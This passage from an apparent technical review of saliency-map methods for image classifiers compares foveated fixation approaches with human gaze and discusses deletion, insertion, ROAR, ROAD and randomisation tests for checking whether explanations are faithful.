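Ten fixations of 20 steps each take about 200 forward and backward passes, plus any restarts, whereas RISE needs thousands of masked images. Users can also choose different target classes for the same photograph. Panda and colleagues used captions as targets for CLIP, a model that matches images with text.

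### Evidence that survives the blur

Suppose that blurring leaves each region of the four-region classifier, S = min(1, A + B) + 0.5C, at a visibility of 0.4, and that a fixation restores one region to 1. The scores are:

| Region shown sharply | Others blurred to 0.4 | Others removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0 |
| A (or B) | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| C | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| D | 1.0 | 0 |

With no fixation, A and B together supply 0.8 points and C supplies 0.2. Fixating A would raise the total for A and B to 1.4, but that total is capped at 1, so the gain is only 0.2. Fixating C gains 0.3, so C comes first. A search that removes the other regions completely would pick A or B first.

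For the same classifier, the strength of the blur determines whether A or C comes first. If v is the visibility of a blurred region, fixating A gains 1 − 2v when v is below 0.5 and nothing otherwise, while fixating C gains 0.5 × (1 − v). The two gains are equal when v is one third, so A comes first under a stronger blur and C under a weaker one.

The best place for the second fixation depends on the memory. If C stayed fully sharp after the first fixation, moving to A or B would raise the score to 1.5. With β at 0.1, C's visibility drops to 0.46 as soon as the fixation leaves it, so moving to A gives a score of 1.23, while staying at C gives 1.3 (with visibility capped at 1). The best place for every fixation is therefore C, and A or B would appear on the map only if a restart happened to leave a fixation there.

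A map that marks only C accounts for 0.3 of the classifier's 1.5 points and omits the evidence in the blurred image, which contributed 1.0. This would matter for a network that recognises beaches by broad bands of blue and yellow, because the blurred copy might be enough for a confident "beach" classification. The loss would then be almost the same wherever the fixation went, so the fixations would stay near their random starting points, and the finished map would still show ten bright blobs. The method is better suited to a watermark made of thin strokes, because a fixation restores the detail that blurring removes.

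Networks can classify many coarse images correctly. In *FOVI*, Blauch, Alvarez and Konkle (2026) tested a small vision transformer that classified 79.4% of ImageNet images correctly at the usual 224 × 224 pixels. A version they adapted to 64 × 64 pixels, with no sharp region, still classified 69.3% correctly. An ordinary classifier not adapted to coarse images would probably lose more accuracy. Even for such a classifier, though, good fixations may add less than one would expect. Schwinn and colleagues gave an ImageNet classifier blurred images and sharpened them one fixation at a time. Its accuracy, averaged over the fixations, was 61% with NeVA's fixations and 54% with random ones.

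A precaution that takes little compute is to run the network on the completely blurred image and report that score beside the map. If that score is nearly as high as the original image's, the fixations explain very little.

### Blur and real peripheral vision

In human vision, resolution falls off continuously with distance from the point of gaze. Blauch and colleagues model this with M(r) = 1/(r + a), where r is the distance in degrees and M is proportional to the number of samples per degree. With a = 0.5, the model takes a tenth as many samples per degree at 4.5 degrees from the centre as at the centre. They estimate that for a person to see sharply everywhere, the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to process what the eyes see, would have to be about 1.2 metres long, or 25 times its actual length.

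FovEx blends one sharp image with one blurred image. Where the window's weight is 0.5, fine detail remains at half its contrast, and two widths from the fixation the weight is still 0.14. A person can't see the finest detail beyond some distance from the point of gaze, but a network might be able to use these faint traces. Panda and colleagues acknowledge that human acuity does not follow a Gaussian exactly and varies with direction, but they regard the Gaussian as a good first approximation.

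*Why We Look Where We Look* (2026) uses a blur that gets stronger with distance from the fixation point. To set its strength, the researchers had 20 people describe 277 images after two or four fixations, on a display that responded to their gaze. They adjusted the blur until their model, given the same fixations, described the images as accurately as the people did.

Even a well-calibrated blur doesn't reproduce crowding. A letter that someone can read in the corner of the eye may become unreadable when other letters are placed on either side, even though it is just as sharp. Blurring removes the same detail from the letter with or without neighbours. Balas, Nakano and Rosenholtz, whose work Blauch and colleagues cite, explain crowding by proposing that the visual system summarises each patch of the periphery with statistics, much as one might describe a texture. The summary might include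 vertical strokes and curves but not which stroke belongs to which letter. The patches are larger towards the edge of the visual field, so more objects are mixed together there.

A texture-like periphery would preserve different evidence from a blurred one. Fur might still be recognizable as a texture with its parts rearranged, but a strong blur would turn it into a plain brown area. The outline of a large object survives blurring but could be lost in a summary that mixes up positions. The same network could therefore need different fixations under the two kinds of periphery. For explaining a network, this dependence on the replacement value matters more than the resemblance to human vision, because the network normally receives the whole image in focus, so neither periphery is the "right" one for it.

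### Agreement with human gaze

Panda and colleagues also compared their maps with human gaze, using MIT1003, a collection of 1,003 photographs. Fifteen people had looked at the photographs for three seconds each, with no task. The main measure, normalised scanpath saliency or NSS, rescales a map to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then averages its values at the places where people looked. A score of 0 is chance level. The other measure, AUC, describes how well the map separates those places from the rest of the image, and its chance level is 0.5. The results for ViT-B/16 were:

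| Method | NSS | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| FovEx | 0.716 | 0.704 |
| RISE | 0.629 | 0.640 |
| Meaningful Perturbation (Fong and Vedaldi's soft masks) | 0.620 | 0.670 |
| GAE (made for transformers) | 0.412 | 0.688 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.236 | 0.558 |
| Class embedding projection (made for transformers) | 0.123 | 0.532 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.037 | 0.509 |

The journal article's abstract reports a 203% gain in NSS over Grad-CAM, while the main text says that the results "almost doubled" compared with Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++. The table supports the abstract, since 0.716 is three times Grad-CAM's 0.236. It is also 19 times the score of Grad-CAM++. But these ratios mean little because zero is chance on this scale, so other methods look far better when compared with one that scores close to zero. Grad-CAM is also a weak baseline here because its maps of a transformer depend so much on the layer and other choices.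 The 14% gain over RISE is more informative, and on AUC the lead over GAE is small.

The comparison lacks an important baseline, the score of a central blob that does not depend on the image. People tend to look towards the middle of a photograph, and Schwinn and colleagues note that a simple blob in the centre predicts very well where people look. FovEx builds its maps from wide, smooth blobs, and photographers usually put the subject near the middle. Without the baseline, one cannot tell how much of the agreement comes from the fixations FovEx selected.

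A map that matches gaze perfectly could still be unfaithful, because a network may rely on something that few viewers would look at for long, such as the watermark on the zebra photographs. MIT1003 also has only one set of gaze records for each photograph. If two networks rely on different parts of a photograph, a method that matches the records for both must be wrong about at least one of them.

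Gaze also depends on what people are trying to do, and the viewers of MIT1003 weren't trying to classify anything. In *Why We Look Where We Look*, a foveated model trained to describe scenes matched human fixations better than models trained to search for objects or classify scenes.

Schwinn and colleagues found that following a classifier closely sometimes made the fixations less like human gaze. A classifier with ImageNet's 1,000 specific classes labelled one photograph "dumbbell", and the fixations it guided stayed on a woman's arm and the object in her hand. Fixations guided by a classifier with only ten broad classes explored more of the scene and were more like human gaze. Still, the narrower fixations may well explain the ImageNet classifier better.

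Schwinn and colleagues also compared two ways of choosing fixations. One was a trained network that received only the partly blurred view. The other adjusted each fixation by gradient descent, as FovEx does, which in effect used the sharp image to choose where to look. The trained network produced more human-like fixations. The researchers suggest that someone with limited vision has to make exploratory fixations to find out what is there, while a search with access to the sharp image does not.

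Panda and colleagues conclude that agreement with gaze is associated with better explanations on standard tests. Their own results are mixed. FovEx agreed best with gaze, but on ViT-B/16 it did worst of the six methods they compared when they deleted the pixels that each map ranked highest. Agreement with gaze is better evidence that a map is plausible to people than that it shows what the network relies on, though plausibility is useful if people are going to use the maps.

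### Networks that classify from glimpses

FovEx's fixations are part of its search for an explanation, since the network it explains normally receives the whole image at once. Other networks classify an image from a series of glimpses. These glimpses seem to explain the answer without a separate method, because the network uses them to reach it. How strong this evidence is depends on what the classifier receives in each glimpse and what information guides the choice of the next one.

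Mnih, Heess and colleagues (2014), in *Recurrent Models of Visual Attention*, built an early network of this kind, called RAM. It takes a glimpse at a random location, updates an internal state, and uses that state to choose the next location. After a fixed number of glimpses it names the class. Ordinary backpropagation cannot train the choice of location, because the network draws each location at random from a distribution. Mnih and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead. The reward R is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the training adjusts the weights in the direction

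average over trials of Σ_t (R − b) × ∇ log π(l_t | earlier glimpses),

where π is the probability of choosing location l_t and b is the reward the network expected. Choices that led to a better result than expected become more likely.

In the simplest experiment, each glimpse was a patch of 8 × 8 pixels from a handwritten digit of 28 × 28 pixels. The network got 42.85% of the digits wrong with one random glimpse and 1.29% wrong with six, slightly better than the 1.35% error of a simple network that received the whole digit. Six patches cover at most 384 of the 784 pixels, so the network received less than half of each image. The location of each glimpse depends only on earlier glimpses and chance, so changing the pixels outside the glimpses would not change the answer if the random draws stayed the same.

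This is a stronger guarantee than any saliency map of an ordinary network provides, but it only rules out parts of the image. It does not show which pixels inside the patches mattered, or whether the network's answer was already fixed after the third glimpse. Researchers could test both by hiding and revealing parts of the glimpses.

The guarantee mostly disappears in RAM's harder tests, because each glimpse contains several patches around the same point, each twice as wide as the last and shrunk to the same number of pixels. On images 60 pixels wide, the patches are 12, 24 and 48 pixels wide, so a single central glimpse coarsely covers 64% of the image. With eight glimpses, RAM got 5.23% of cluttered digits wrong, compared with 7.83% for a convolutional network of similar size. Pictures of its path show the glimpses moving around the digit and away from the clutter. But the coarse outer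 patches also reach the classifier, so a place far from every fixation may still have affected the answer.

*Multiple Object Recognition with Visual Attention* (2014) adds a context network that provides hints about where to look first. To stop the classifier from using this context directly, the researchers connected the context network and the classifier to different layers of the recurrent network, which carries information from one glimpse to the next. The context can still affect the answer because it influences which glimpses the classifier gets.

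*Saccader* (Elsayed, Kornblith and Le, 2019) has a larger version of the same gap. Its classifier processes patches of 77 × 77 pixels from images of 224 × 224 pixels, with 361 possible locations. The network selects six patches, computes class scores from each one separately, and averages them, so each patch's contribution to the final score is known exactly. In the most accurate version, which used larger images and a stronger classifier, the patches covered 29% of the image and the top answer was right 75% of the time.

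However, the part of Saccader that selects the patches has access to the whole image. It could recognise a dog from the complete picture and then select the six patches that look most like a dog, so the selection itself would encode the answer. The second of its three training steps encourages something similar by teaching the network to select locations in order of their highest class score. Elsayed and colleagues acknowledge that the selection "remains difficult to interpret". They also blacked out the selected patches and gave the images to a separate ResNet-50. Its accuracy fell more than when they blacked out patches selected in other ways. This shows that the patches contain useful evidence about the class, but it doesn't explain why Saccader selected them.

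Recent systems often deliberately start with an overview. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Emulating Human-like Adaptive Vision for Efficient and Flexible Machine Visual Perception*, present AdaptiveNN, which glances quickly at the whole scene, then fixates on parts of it until it has enough information. They report up to 28 times less computation without a loss of accuracy, and describe the fixations as a window into the model's decisions. In a pneumonia test, a version trained only on image labels fixated on lung lesions, in agreement with clinicians. This makes the fixations plausible as explanations, and they show where the system directed its computation. But the opening glance feeds into every later step, so the model may also have used evidence from elsewhere in the scan.

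In FoAViS, by Hassler, Henrich and colleagues (2026), the choice of location depends only on what earlier glimpses have put in memory, as in RAM. Each glimpse takes 4,096 samples, packed densely around the fixation and spread out further away. The first glimpse is always at the centre and coarsely covers the whole image. A later glimpse from the edge can miss the far corners, but it still includes some samples from the opposite side. Comparing learned fixations with random ones shows how much the choice of location matters:

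| Test | Central glimpse only | Four glimpses, random locations | Four glimpses, learned locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits among letters | 76.4% | 90.6% | 99.4% |
| ImageNet | 58.8% | 63.7% | 68.5% |

Hassler and colleagues trained the networks in the random-location column on random locations. For small digits among distracting letters, looking in the right place nearly eliminates errors. On ImageNet, most of the accuracy comes from the first glimpse, which the network did not choose, and learned locations add about five points over random ones. A path drawn over an ImageNet photograph therefore explains only a modest part of the network's performance.

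A fixation may also be in a different place from the evidence. FoAViS avoids fixating on the edge of an image, which Hassler and colleagues attribute to efficiency, since much of the sharp area would fall outside the image. The fixation nearest to an object at the edge may therefore lie some way further into the image. They also compared FoAViS's paths with human gaze on MIT1003. Both FoAViS and people favoured horizontal and vertical movements, but people made shorter movements and often followed a long jump with several short ones, which FoAViS did not do.

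Some foveated networks do not learn where to look. *CanViT* (2026) learns from glimpses with random positions and zoom levels, and reaches 84.5% on ImageNet after further training. Since this training does not depend on any particular method of choosing glimpses, a user can add a method afterwards, and the sequence of glimpses would then partly reflect the method chosen.

FOVI's fixations are random in testing too, within a central area of the image, and the network averages its class scores over them, so their locations don't indicate which parts of the image are important. Its largest version classified 84.4% of ImageNet images correctly from a single fixation with 3,976 samples, compared with 87.1% for the original network with 50,176 pixels. Because the fixation is random, this accuracy can't come from choosing the right place to look. Part of the reason is probably that ImageNet photographs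 tend to show their main object near the centre, and the rest is that a well-trained network can get useful information from a coarse periphery.

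## Testing a map by removing what it marks

Any saliency map implies a prediction that one can test. If the map is faithful, removing the places it ranks highest should lower the class score more than removing other places. Deletion and insertion curves turn this prediction into numbers. Petsiuk and colleagues gave the curves their usual form when they introduced RISE:

1. Rank the pixels from most to least important according to the map.
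2. For deletion, start with the complete image and replace the pixels with a constant colour, one batch at a time, in that order. Record the probability of the class after each batch.
3. For insertion, start with a heavily blurred copy and restore the pixels in the same order, again recording the probability.
4. Plot each set of probabilities against the share of pixels changed, and measure the area under the curve.

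With n equal steps and recorded values h_0, h_1, …, h_n, the trapezoid rule gives

area = (1/n) × [(h_0 + h_1)/2 + (h_1 + h_2)/2 + … + (h_(n−1) + h_n)/2].

A good map should have a small deletion area, because the probability drops early, and a large insertion area, because it rises early. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) interprets a deletion area of 0.27 for a photograph of an albatross as meaning that about 27% of the pixels must be removed before the network no longer recognises the bird. That interpretation holds if the probability stays near 1 and then collapses, but a curve that falls slowly from 0.5 can have the same area.

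Petsiuk and colleagues used different replacement values in the two tests. They avoided blur for deletion because a good classifier can often recover the details of a small blurred patch from its surroundings, which weakens the test. They preferred blur for insertion because a plain background can create false evidence, as it can with RISE's masks. The choice is sensible, but a difference between a map's two results may then come partly from the replacement value.

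### Redundancy and the order of removal

In the four-region example, S = min(1, A + B) + 0.5C, both tests can replace a region by setting its visibility to zero. The areas can exceed 1 because they are calculated from class scores instead of probabilities.

| Order | Scores during insertion | Insertion area | Scores during deletion | Deletion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, B, D | 0, 1, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.19 | 1.5, 1.5, 1, 0, 0 | 0.81 |
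| A, B, C, D | 0, 1, 1, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.06 | 1.5, 1.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.69 |
| C, A, B, D | 0, 0.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.06 | 1.5, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.69 |
| Average of all 24 orders | 0, 0.63, 1.08, 1.38, 1.5 | 0.96 | 1.5, 1.38, 1.08, 0.63, 0 | 0.96 |

For the first row, the insertion area is (0.5 + 1.25 + 1.5 + 1.5)/4 = 1.19. This order scores better on insertion, where higher is better, and the second order scores better on deletion, where lower is better.

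The cause is that A and B are redundant. During insertion, B adds nothing once A is visible, so the best order puts C between them. During deletion, removing A has no effect until B is also removed, so the best order removes A and B one after the other. No order can therefore be best on both tests. Subtracting one area from the other doesn't favour any of the orders, because the difference is 0.375 for all three.

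The curves also use only the order of a map's values. Integrated Gradients gives A, B and C 0.5 each, so its row in the table depends on how the program breaks ties.

Another test, called infidelity, does use the map's values. It adds up the values of the hidden regions, compares the total with the actual drop in the score, and averages the squared error over many choices of what to hide. With one region hidden at a time, the plain gradient (0, 0, 0.5, 0) has no error, while Integrated Gradients has an average squared error of 0.125. With three hidden at a time, the gradient's error rises to 0.5, while that of Integrated Gradients stays at 0.125. So this test can also favour either map, depending on how many regions are hidden.

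Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that such reversals are possible between any two of infidelity, a sufficiency test and a necessity test. They argue that "faithful" leaves three things open: what the explanation claims about the model, which altered inputs bear on that claim, and how to combine the results. On this view, the choice of test should depend on what the map is for, with insertion used for questions about sufficiency and deletion for questions about necessity. This seems right for disagreements caused by redundancy, but others arise because the altered images confuse the network.

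### Average drop

Average drop is a simpler test of sufficiency. It multiplies the image by the map, so that only the marked parts stay visible, and measures how much of the network's confidence is lost. If y is the output for the full image and o is the output for the masked one, the drop is

100 × max(0, y − o)/y,

averaged over many images. *Grad-CAM++* (2017) used it to compare that method with Grad-CAM. In the four-region example, showing only A and C gives a drop of 0%, and showing only A and B gives 33%. But showing the whole image also gives 0%, and the score has no penalty for doing so.

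*Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (Poppi, Cornia and colleagues, 2021) showed that a useless map can score well, using a method called Fake-CAM that marks everything except the top-left corner. On VGG-16 its average drop was 0.15%, compared with 26% for Score-CAM and 66% for Grad-CAM, where lower is better. Fake-CAM did worse than Grad-CAM on deletion, with an area of 0.33 against 0.11 (lower is better), but better on insertion, with 0.36 against 0.20 (higher is better).

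Poppi and colleagues propose combining average drop with two other measures: how little the map changes when it is recomputed on the masked image, and how small the marked area is. Fake-CAM scores almost zero on the combination. However, a small map is not necessarily faithful, and if a network used the whole scene, a faithful map would score badly.

### Images the network has never encountered

The main objection to all these tests is that a photograph with a blacked-out region is unlike anything in the training data. The score may fall because the network has lost evidence, or because the blacked-out region itself causes errors.

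Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on clean images fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. When they trained new networks on images damaged in the same way, accuracy was 63.5%. The damaged images therefore still contained most of the information needed to classify them, but the first network could not use it.

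The damage also pushes networks towards particular wrong answers. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out square patches and found that ResNet-50 increasingly labelled images "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", apparently because of the pattern of squares. With a quarter of the image gone, its answers were largely unrelated to the subject. The researchers then removed the regions ranked highest by four maps: the network's own, one from a second network of the same design, one from a vision transformer, and a random one. Removing these regions changed the network's answers at about the same rate for all four maps, so the test could not distinguish a real map from a random one.

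The choice of replacement can also decide which method wins. On handwritten digits, Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, compared a gradient map, Kernel SHAP (which estimates SHAP values from masked images) and layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, which passes the class score back through the network layer by layer. Lower results are better:

| Method | Removed pixels replaced with noise | Removed pixels blurred |
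|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| Kernel SHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |
| LRP | 25.19 | 19.31 |

Changing the replacement moves LRP from last to first in the ranking. Both replacements are common, so a researcher could pick the one that favours a preferred method without looking improper. Wickstrøm and colleagues suggest ranking the methods across many reasonable settings instead of one.

*Learn to Rank* (2026) trains a model to produce maps that score well on the deletion and insertion tests, as measured by the areas under their curves. To make this possible, it replaces the sorting of pixels with a smooth approximation that gradients can pass through. Because the model is trained on those areas, they are not independent evidence that its maps are good. If blacking out part of an image lowers the classifier's score for the wrong reason, the model may learn to exploit that.

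### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues' remedy is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". For each explanation method, they made a map for every training and test image, replaced the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the average colour, and trained new networks from scratch on the altered images. Because the new networks were trained on images altered in this way, low accuracy probably means that the removed pixels held information the remaining ones lack. As controls, they also chose pixels at random and with an edge detector, neither of which depends on the network. Several well-known explanation methods did no better than choosing pixels at random.

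The computation is enormous. Hooker and colleagues produced 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each.

More seriously, ROAR tests a different network from the one that needs explaining. For the horse and zebra classifier that learned only the watermark, a faithful map marks the watermark. But if one removes the watermark and retrains, the new network can learn the stripes instead, so accuracy stays high and the faithful map scores badly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy might not fall until every redundant feature is gone, and they test several levels of removal partly for this reason. Testing several levels would help with A and B in the four-region example, but not with the zebra, because the original network never used the stripes and a faithful map need not rank them highly.

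Retraining also lets the new network learn from the shape of the holes. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 using the masks alone. With masks from one version of Integrated Gradients, it reached nearly 80% accuracy, compared with about 85% for complete images. Learned selectors have the same kind of leak, but here it can make a good map look bad, because accuracy stays high even after the important pixels are removed.

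A third weakness is that ROAR's results depend on how scattered the removed pixels are. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed 90% of each image in a collection of bird photographs. The retrained network was right 62% of the time when the pixels were removed individually at random, but 5% of the time when they were removed as one random rectangle. Neither choice uses any knowledge of the network, yet the rectangle appears to be a far better explanation under ROAR.

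They also blurred existing maps slightly before running the test. In 76 of 81 comparisons, this lowered the retrained accuracy, which counts as an improvement. Blurring a map without using the network cannot add information about the network, so the improvement must have another cause.

Song and colleagues give a two-pixel example of how this can happen, in which the label depends only on the first pixel. The map marks the first pixel for one network and the second pixel for another, so removing the marked pixel removes the information about the label in only half the cases. If every map instead marks the first pixel, retrained accuracy falls to chance, which is a perfect result, even though the map is now the same for both networks.

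*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) reduces the computation by training the network further only once, on images with random parts missing, and then testing every method on that network. The tests never remove more of an image than was removed during that training. To check the test itself, the paper adds increasing noise to Grad-CAM maps, so that the correct order of the maps is known in advance. A perfect ranking would give a rank correlation of −1. On CIFAR-100, plain deletion scored 0.81 and ROAR scored 0.99, which means that both ranked the noisier maps as better, while F-Fidelity scored −0.60. On a small version of ImageNet, F-Fidelity scored −1.00.

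Oddly, ROAR favoured noisy maps in this experiment but smooth ones in Song and colleagues'. The direction of its bias may depend on the dataset and on how the noise enters the map. F-Fidelity shares ROAR's deeper problem, because its further training also changes the network, though presumably less than training from scratch does.

### Filling in from neighbours

Rong and colleagues' own remedy is to make the holes hard to notice. Their test, ROAD ("remove and debias"), estimates each missing pixel from the eight around it:

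missing pixel = (1/6) × (sum of the 4 direct neighbours) + (1/12) × (sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours).

The weights add up to 1. Where several neighbouring pixels are missing, their equations depend on each other, so the program solves them together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't detect the exact pattern.

The ROAD study ranked eight saliency methods twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. When the removed pixels were filled with a constant colour, the two rankings had a correlation of about 0. With ROAD's filling, the correlation was about 0.6. Retraining the network also barely affected the rankings, since those with and without it had correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two removal orders. ROAD therefore skips retraining, and it took 33 seconds per method compared with 3,903 for ROAR.

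Removing the least important pixels first reverses insertion, so that ranking tests whether the marked pixels are sufficient, while the ranking from removing the most important first tests whether they are necessary. The two can legitimately disagree to some extent, as the four-region example shows, and Rong and colleagues accept that perfect agreement might not be desirable. But redundancy alone is unlikely to make the rankings completely unrelated, so much of the disagreement when removed pixels were filled with a constant colour was probably an artefact.

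Filling can easily reconstruct scattered pixels from their neighbours, but it turns a large missing area into a smooth smear, which is also unlike a photograph. Maps made of blobs, such as Grad-CAM's, produce these large areas. This may be one reason why ROAD, like ROAR, gives smooth maps better scores. Blurring the maps improved the result in 78 of Song and colleagues' 81 comparisons.

### Masking attention in a transformer

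A convolutional network needs a value for every pixel, but a vision transformer can run without some of its image patches, so the removed patches need no replacement values. One can drop their tokens before the first layer, or keep the tokens and set other tokens' attention weights on them to zero (attention masking).

When Jain and colleagues dropped tokens, the transformer kept its original answer even with large parts of the image gone, and when its answer did change, the new one was usually related. Training the transformer on images with missing patches made little difference, so the original network could be tested without retraining. Removing what the network's own map marked now changed its answers faster than removing what the other three maps marked, including the random one. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) also shows masked images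 that ResNet-50 gets wrong but transformers classify correctly when the masked tokens are dropped.

This method works only for networks that process images as tokens, and because it removes whole patches, it cannot test fine detail within a patch. The transformer also still receives the positions of the remaining patches, which in principle give it the shape of the hole, although without retraining it has had no chance to learn what that shape means.

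### The breast MRI study

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) tested how much the replacement matters for a medical transformer. The study used 1,022 MRI scans of single breasts, each labelled as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one, and kept 116 for testing. The transformer processes each scan as a series of slices and combines them into one classification.

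The comparison covered seven methods. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM work on patch tokens. Last-layer attention shows the class token's attention weights for the patches, and attention rollout combines such weights across all layers. Grad-SAM, Gradient Attention Rollout and GMAR combine attention weights with gradients. The four replacement strategies were black and white (both values outside the range of any test scan), the lowest intensity in the scan, and attention masking.

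The deletion areas for four of the methods that explain a particular class were as follows, with lower areas being better:

| Order of removal | Black | White | Lowest intensity | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
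| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

GMAR's results were close to Grad-SAM's, though the study gives its area under attention masking as 0.412 in one place and about 0.445 in another.

Under black masking, Grad-CAM was barely better than random, and HiResCAM was slightly worse. Under attention masking, Grad-CAM was far better than random. Its area hardly changed between the two, but the random control's area rose from 0.355 to 0.512. Black patches seem to ruin the classification wherever they are, so even a good map can do little better than random. The areas are averages over the three classes, so they would be exactly one third if the network gave the same three probabilities for every damaged scan. All the black-masking results are close to that.

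Poolpol and colleagues conclude that attention masking is the most principled choice. Their results support this, but a well-chosen constant can come close. Filling the removed areas with the lowest intensity, which in an MRI scan is probably the dark background, gave Grad-CAM a lead over random of 0.153, compared with 0.176 under attention masking and 0.008 under black.

The study's second finding concerns the class. Last-layer attention and attention rollout produce one map per scan, whatever class one asks about, while Grad-CAM produces a separate map for each class. A deletion test follows the probability of one class, so it favours maps made for that class. To compare the methods on equal terms, Poolpol and colleagues also averaged each class-specific method's maps over the three classes, using absolute gradients. These are the areas under attention masking:

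| Method | Deletion, one class | Deletion, no class | Insertion, one class | Insertion, no class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.336 | 0.475 | 0.637 | 0.528 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.336 | 0.409 | 0.621 | 0.537 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.412 | 0.403 | 0.525 | 0.539 |
| HiResCAM | 0.417 | 0.421 | 0.583 | 0.568 |
| Last-layer attention | – | 0.407 | – | 0.562 |
| Attention rollout | – | 0.413 | – | 0.565 |
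| Random | 0.512 | 0.512 | 0.505 | 0.505 |

When the methods aren't given the class to explain, five of the six have deletion areas between 0.403 and 0.421. Grad-CAM goes from clearly better than last-layer attention to clearly worse, so much of its lead came from being given the class. Averaging is only one way to remove that information, though, and it may suit Grad-CAM badly. Poolpol and colleagues don't claim it is the best way.

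The network was right on only 57% of the test scans. The researchers correctly point out that a map can be faithful to a poor network, but it is unclear whether the same methods would do best on a better one. With only 116 scans and one network, the study is stronger evidence that the test's design matters than that any particular method is best. Looking at the maps would not have shown which method was best either, since most of the class-specific methods highlighted the lesion in malignant cases but still got quite different results.

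### A short protocol

1. Choose the replacement before looking at the results. For a transformer, mask attention. For a convolutional network, fill in from neighbours, and repeat the test with at least one other replacement, such as blur. If the ranking of the methods changes, report both rankings.
2. Follow the class that the map explains, which is usually the class the network chose for the complete image, and keep to it even if another class overtakes it during the test. The true class is a different target whenever the network is wrong. Compare class-specific maps with each other, and compare them with class-agnostic maps only after removing the class from both.
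3. Include a random control with the same texture as the map. Random pixels are a fair control for a grainy gradient map, but a coarse Grad-CAM map needs random blocks of about the same size. Average over several random draws, and add an edge detector to check whether the map does better than the outlines in the photograph.
4. Report the deletion and insertion curves as well as their areas, with the spread across images. Give the replacement value, the number of pixels removed per step, the rule for breaking ties, and the network's output when everything has been removed. If the random control falls almost as fast as the map, try another replacement before drawing any conclusion about the map.

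## Checking a map against random networks and known answers

The result of a removal test depends on what replaces the removed pixels. A randomisation test avoids this problem because it changes the network, not the image. If a map explains what a network has learned, it should change when random numbers replace the learned weights. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) motivates the test with an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines the shapes in an image. The detector's output looks much like some saliency maps, but it can't explain what a network has learned because the detector doesn't use a network.

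### Replacing the weights layer by layer

The main version of the test works as follows:

1. Make a map for the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer, which computes the class scores, with random numbers, and make the map again.
3. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until no learned weights remain. For Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, this took 17 stages.
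4. Compare the map from each stage with the original.

Adebayo and colleagues also randomised one layer at a time and kept the others as trained, to find out which layers a map depends on.

They compared the maps in several ways. Rank correlation is 1 if two maps put the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. They calculated it both with and without the signs of the maps' values. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the maps patch by patch, and another measure compares the directions of their edges.

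Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially, so both methods passed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed even when the whole network was random. Theoretical work that Adebayo and colleagues cite suggests that Guided Backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image, and Guided Grad-CAM has the same fault because it builds on that method.

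In the Integrated Gradients and gradient times input maps of a junco, a small bird, the bird's outline was still visible after several stages of randomization. The outline comes from the photograph, because both methods multiply gradients by pixel values. The rank correlation with the original map stayed high when the signs of the map's values were ignored, but when they were kept, it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

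A random network's map can outline objects even without this multiplication. Adebayo and colleagues analyze a small network with one 3 × 3 filter, a ReLU at each position and a final sum. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the ReLUs around it are on. In a uniform area these ReLUs are all in the same state, so the gradient is constant, but near an edge some of them switch and the gradient changes. They suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks.

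Their other test randomises the labels instead of the weights. They trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks got more than 95% of those labels right. Such a network has memorised its training images and does no better than chance on new ones. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps again changed, while Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten zero.

### Easy tasks and misleading similarity scores

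Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the result depends on the task. When a handwritten digit is the only thing in an image, a random network may respond mainly to the digit, as a trained network should. Their maps could then be similar and both be right. Many ImageNet photographs have the same problem because they show one object in the centre.

They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network has to ignore something conspicuous. In one, each image paired a photograph from one group of classes, such as espresso, with a photograph from another, such as baboon, and only the first group determined the label. Guided Backpropagation marked both photographs for a random network, but only the espresso for a network trained on the task. For images of digits with an added shape, it also correctly marked whichever of the two the network had learned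 to classify.

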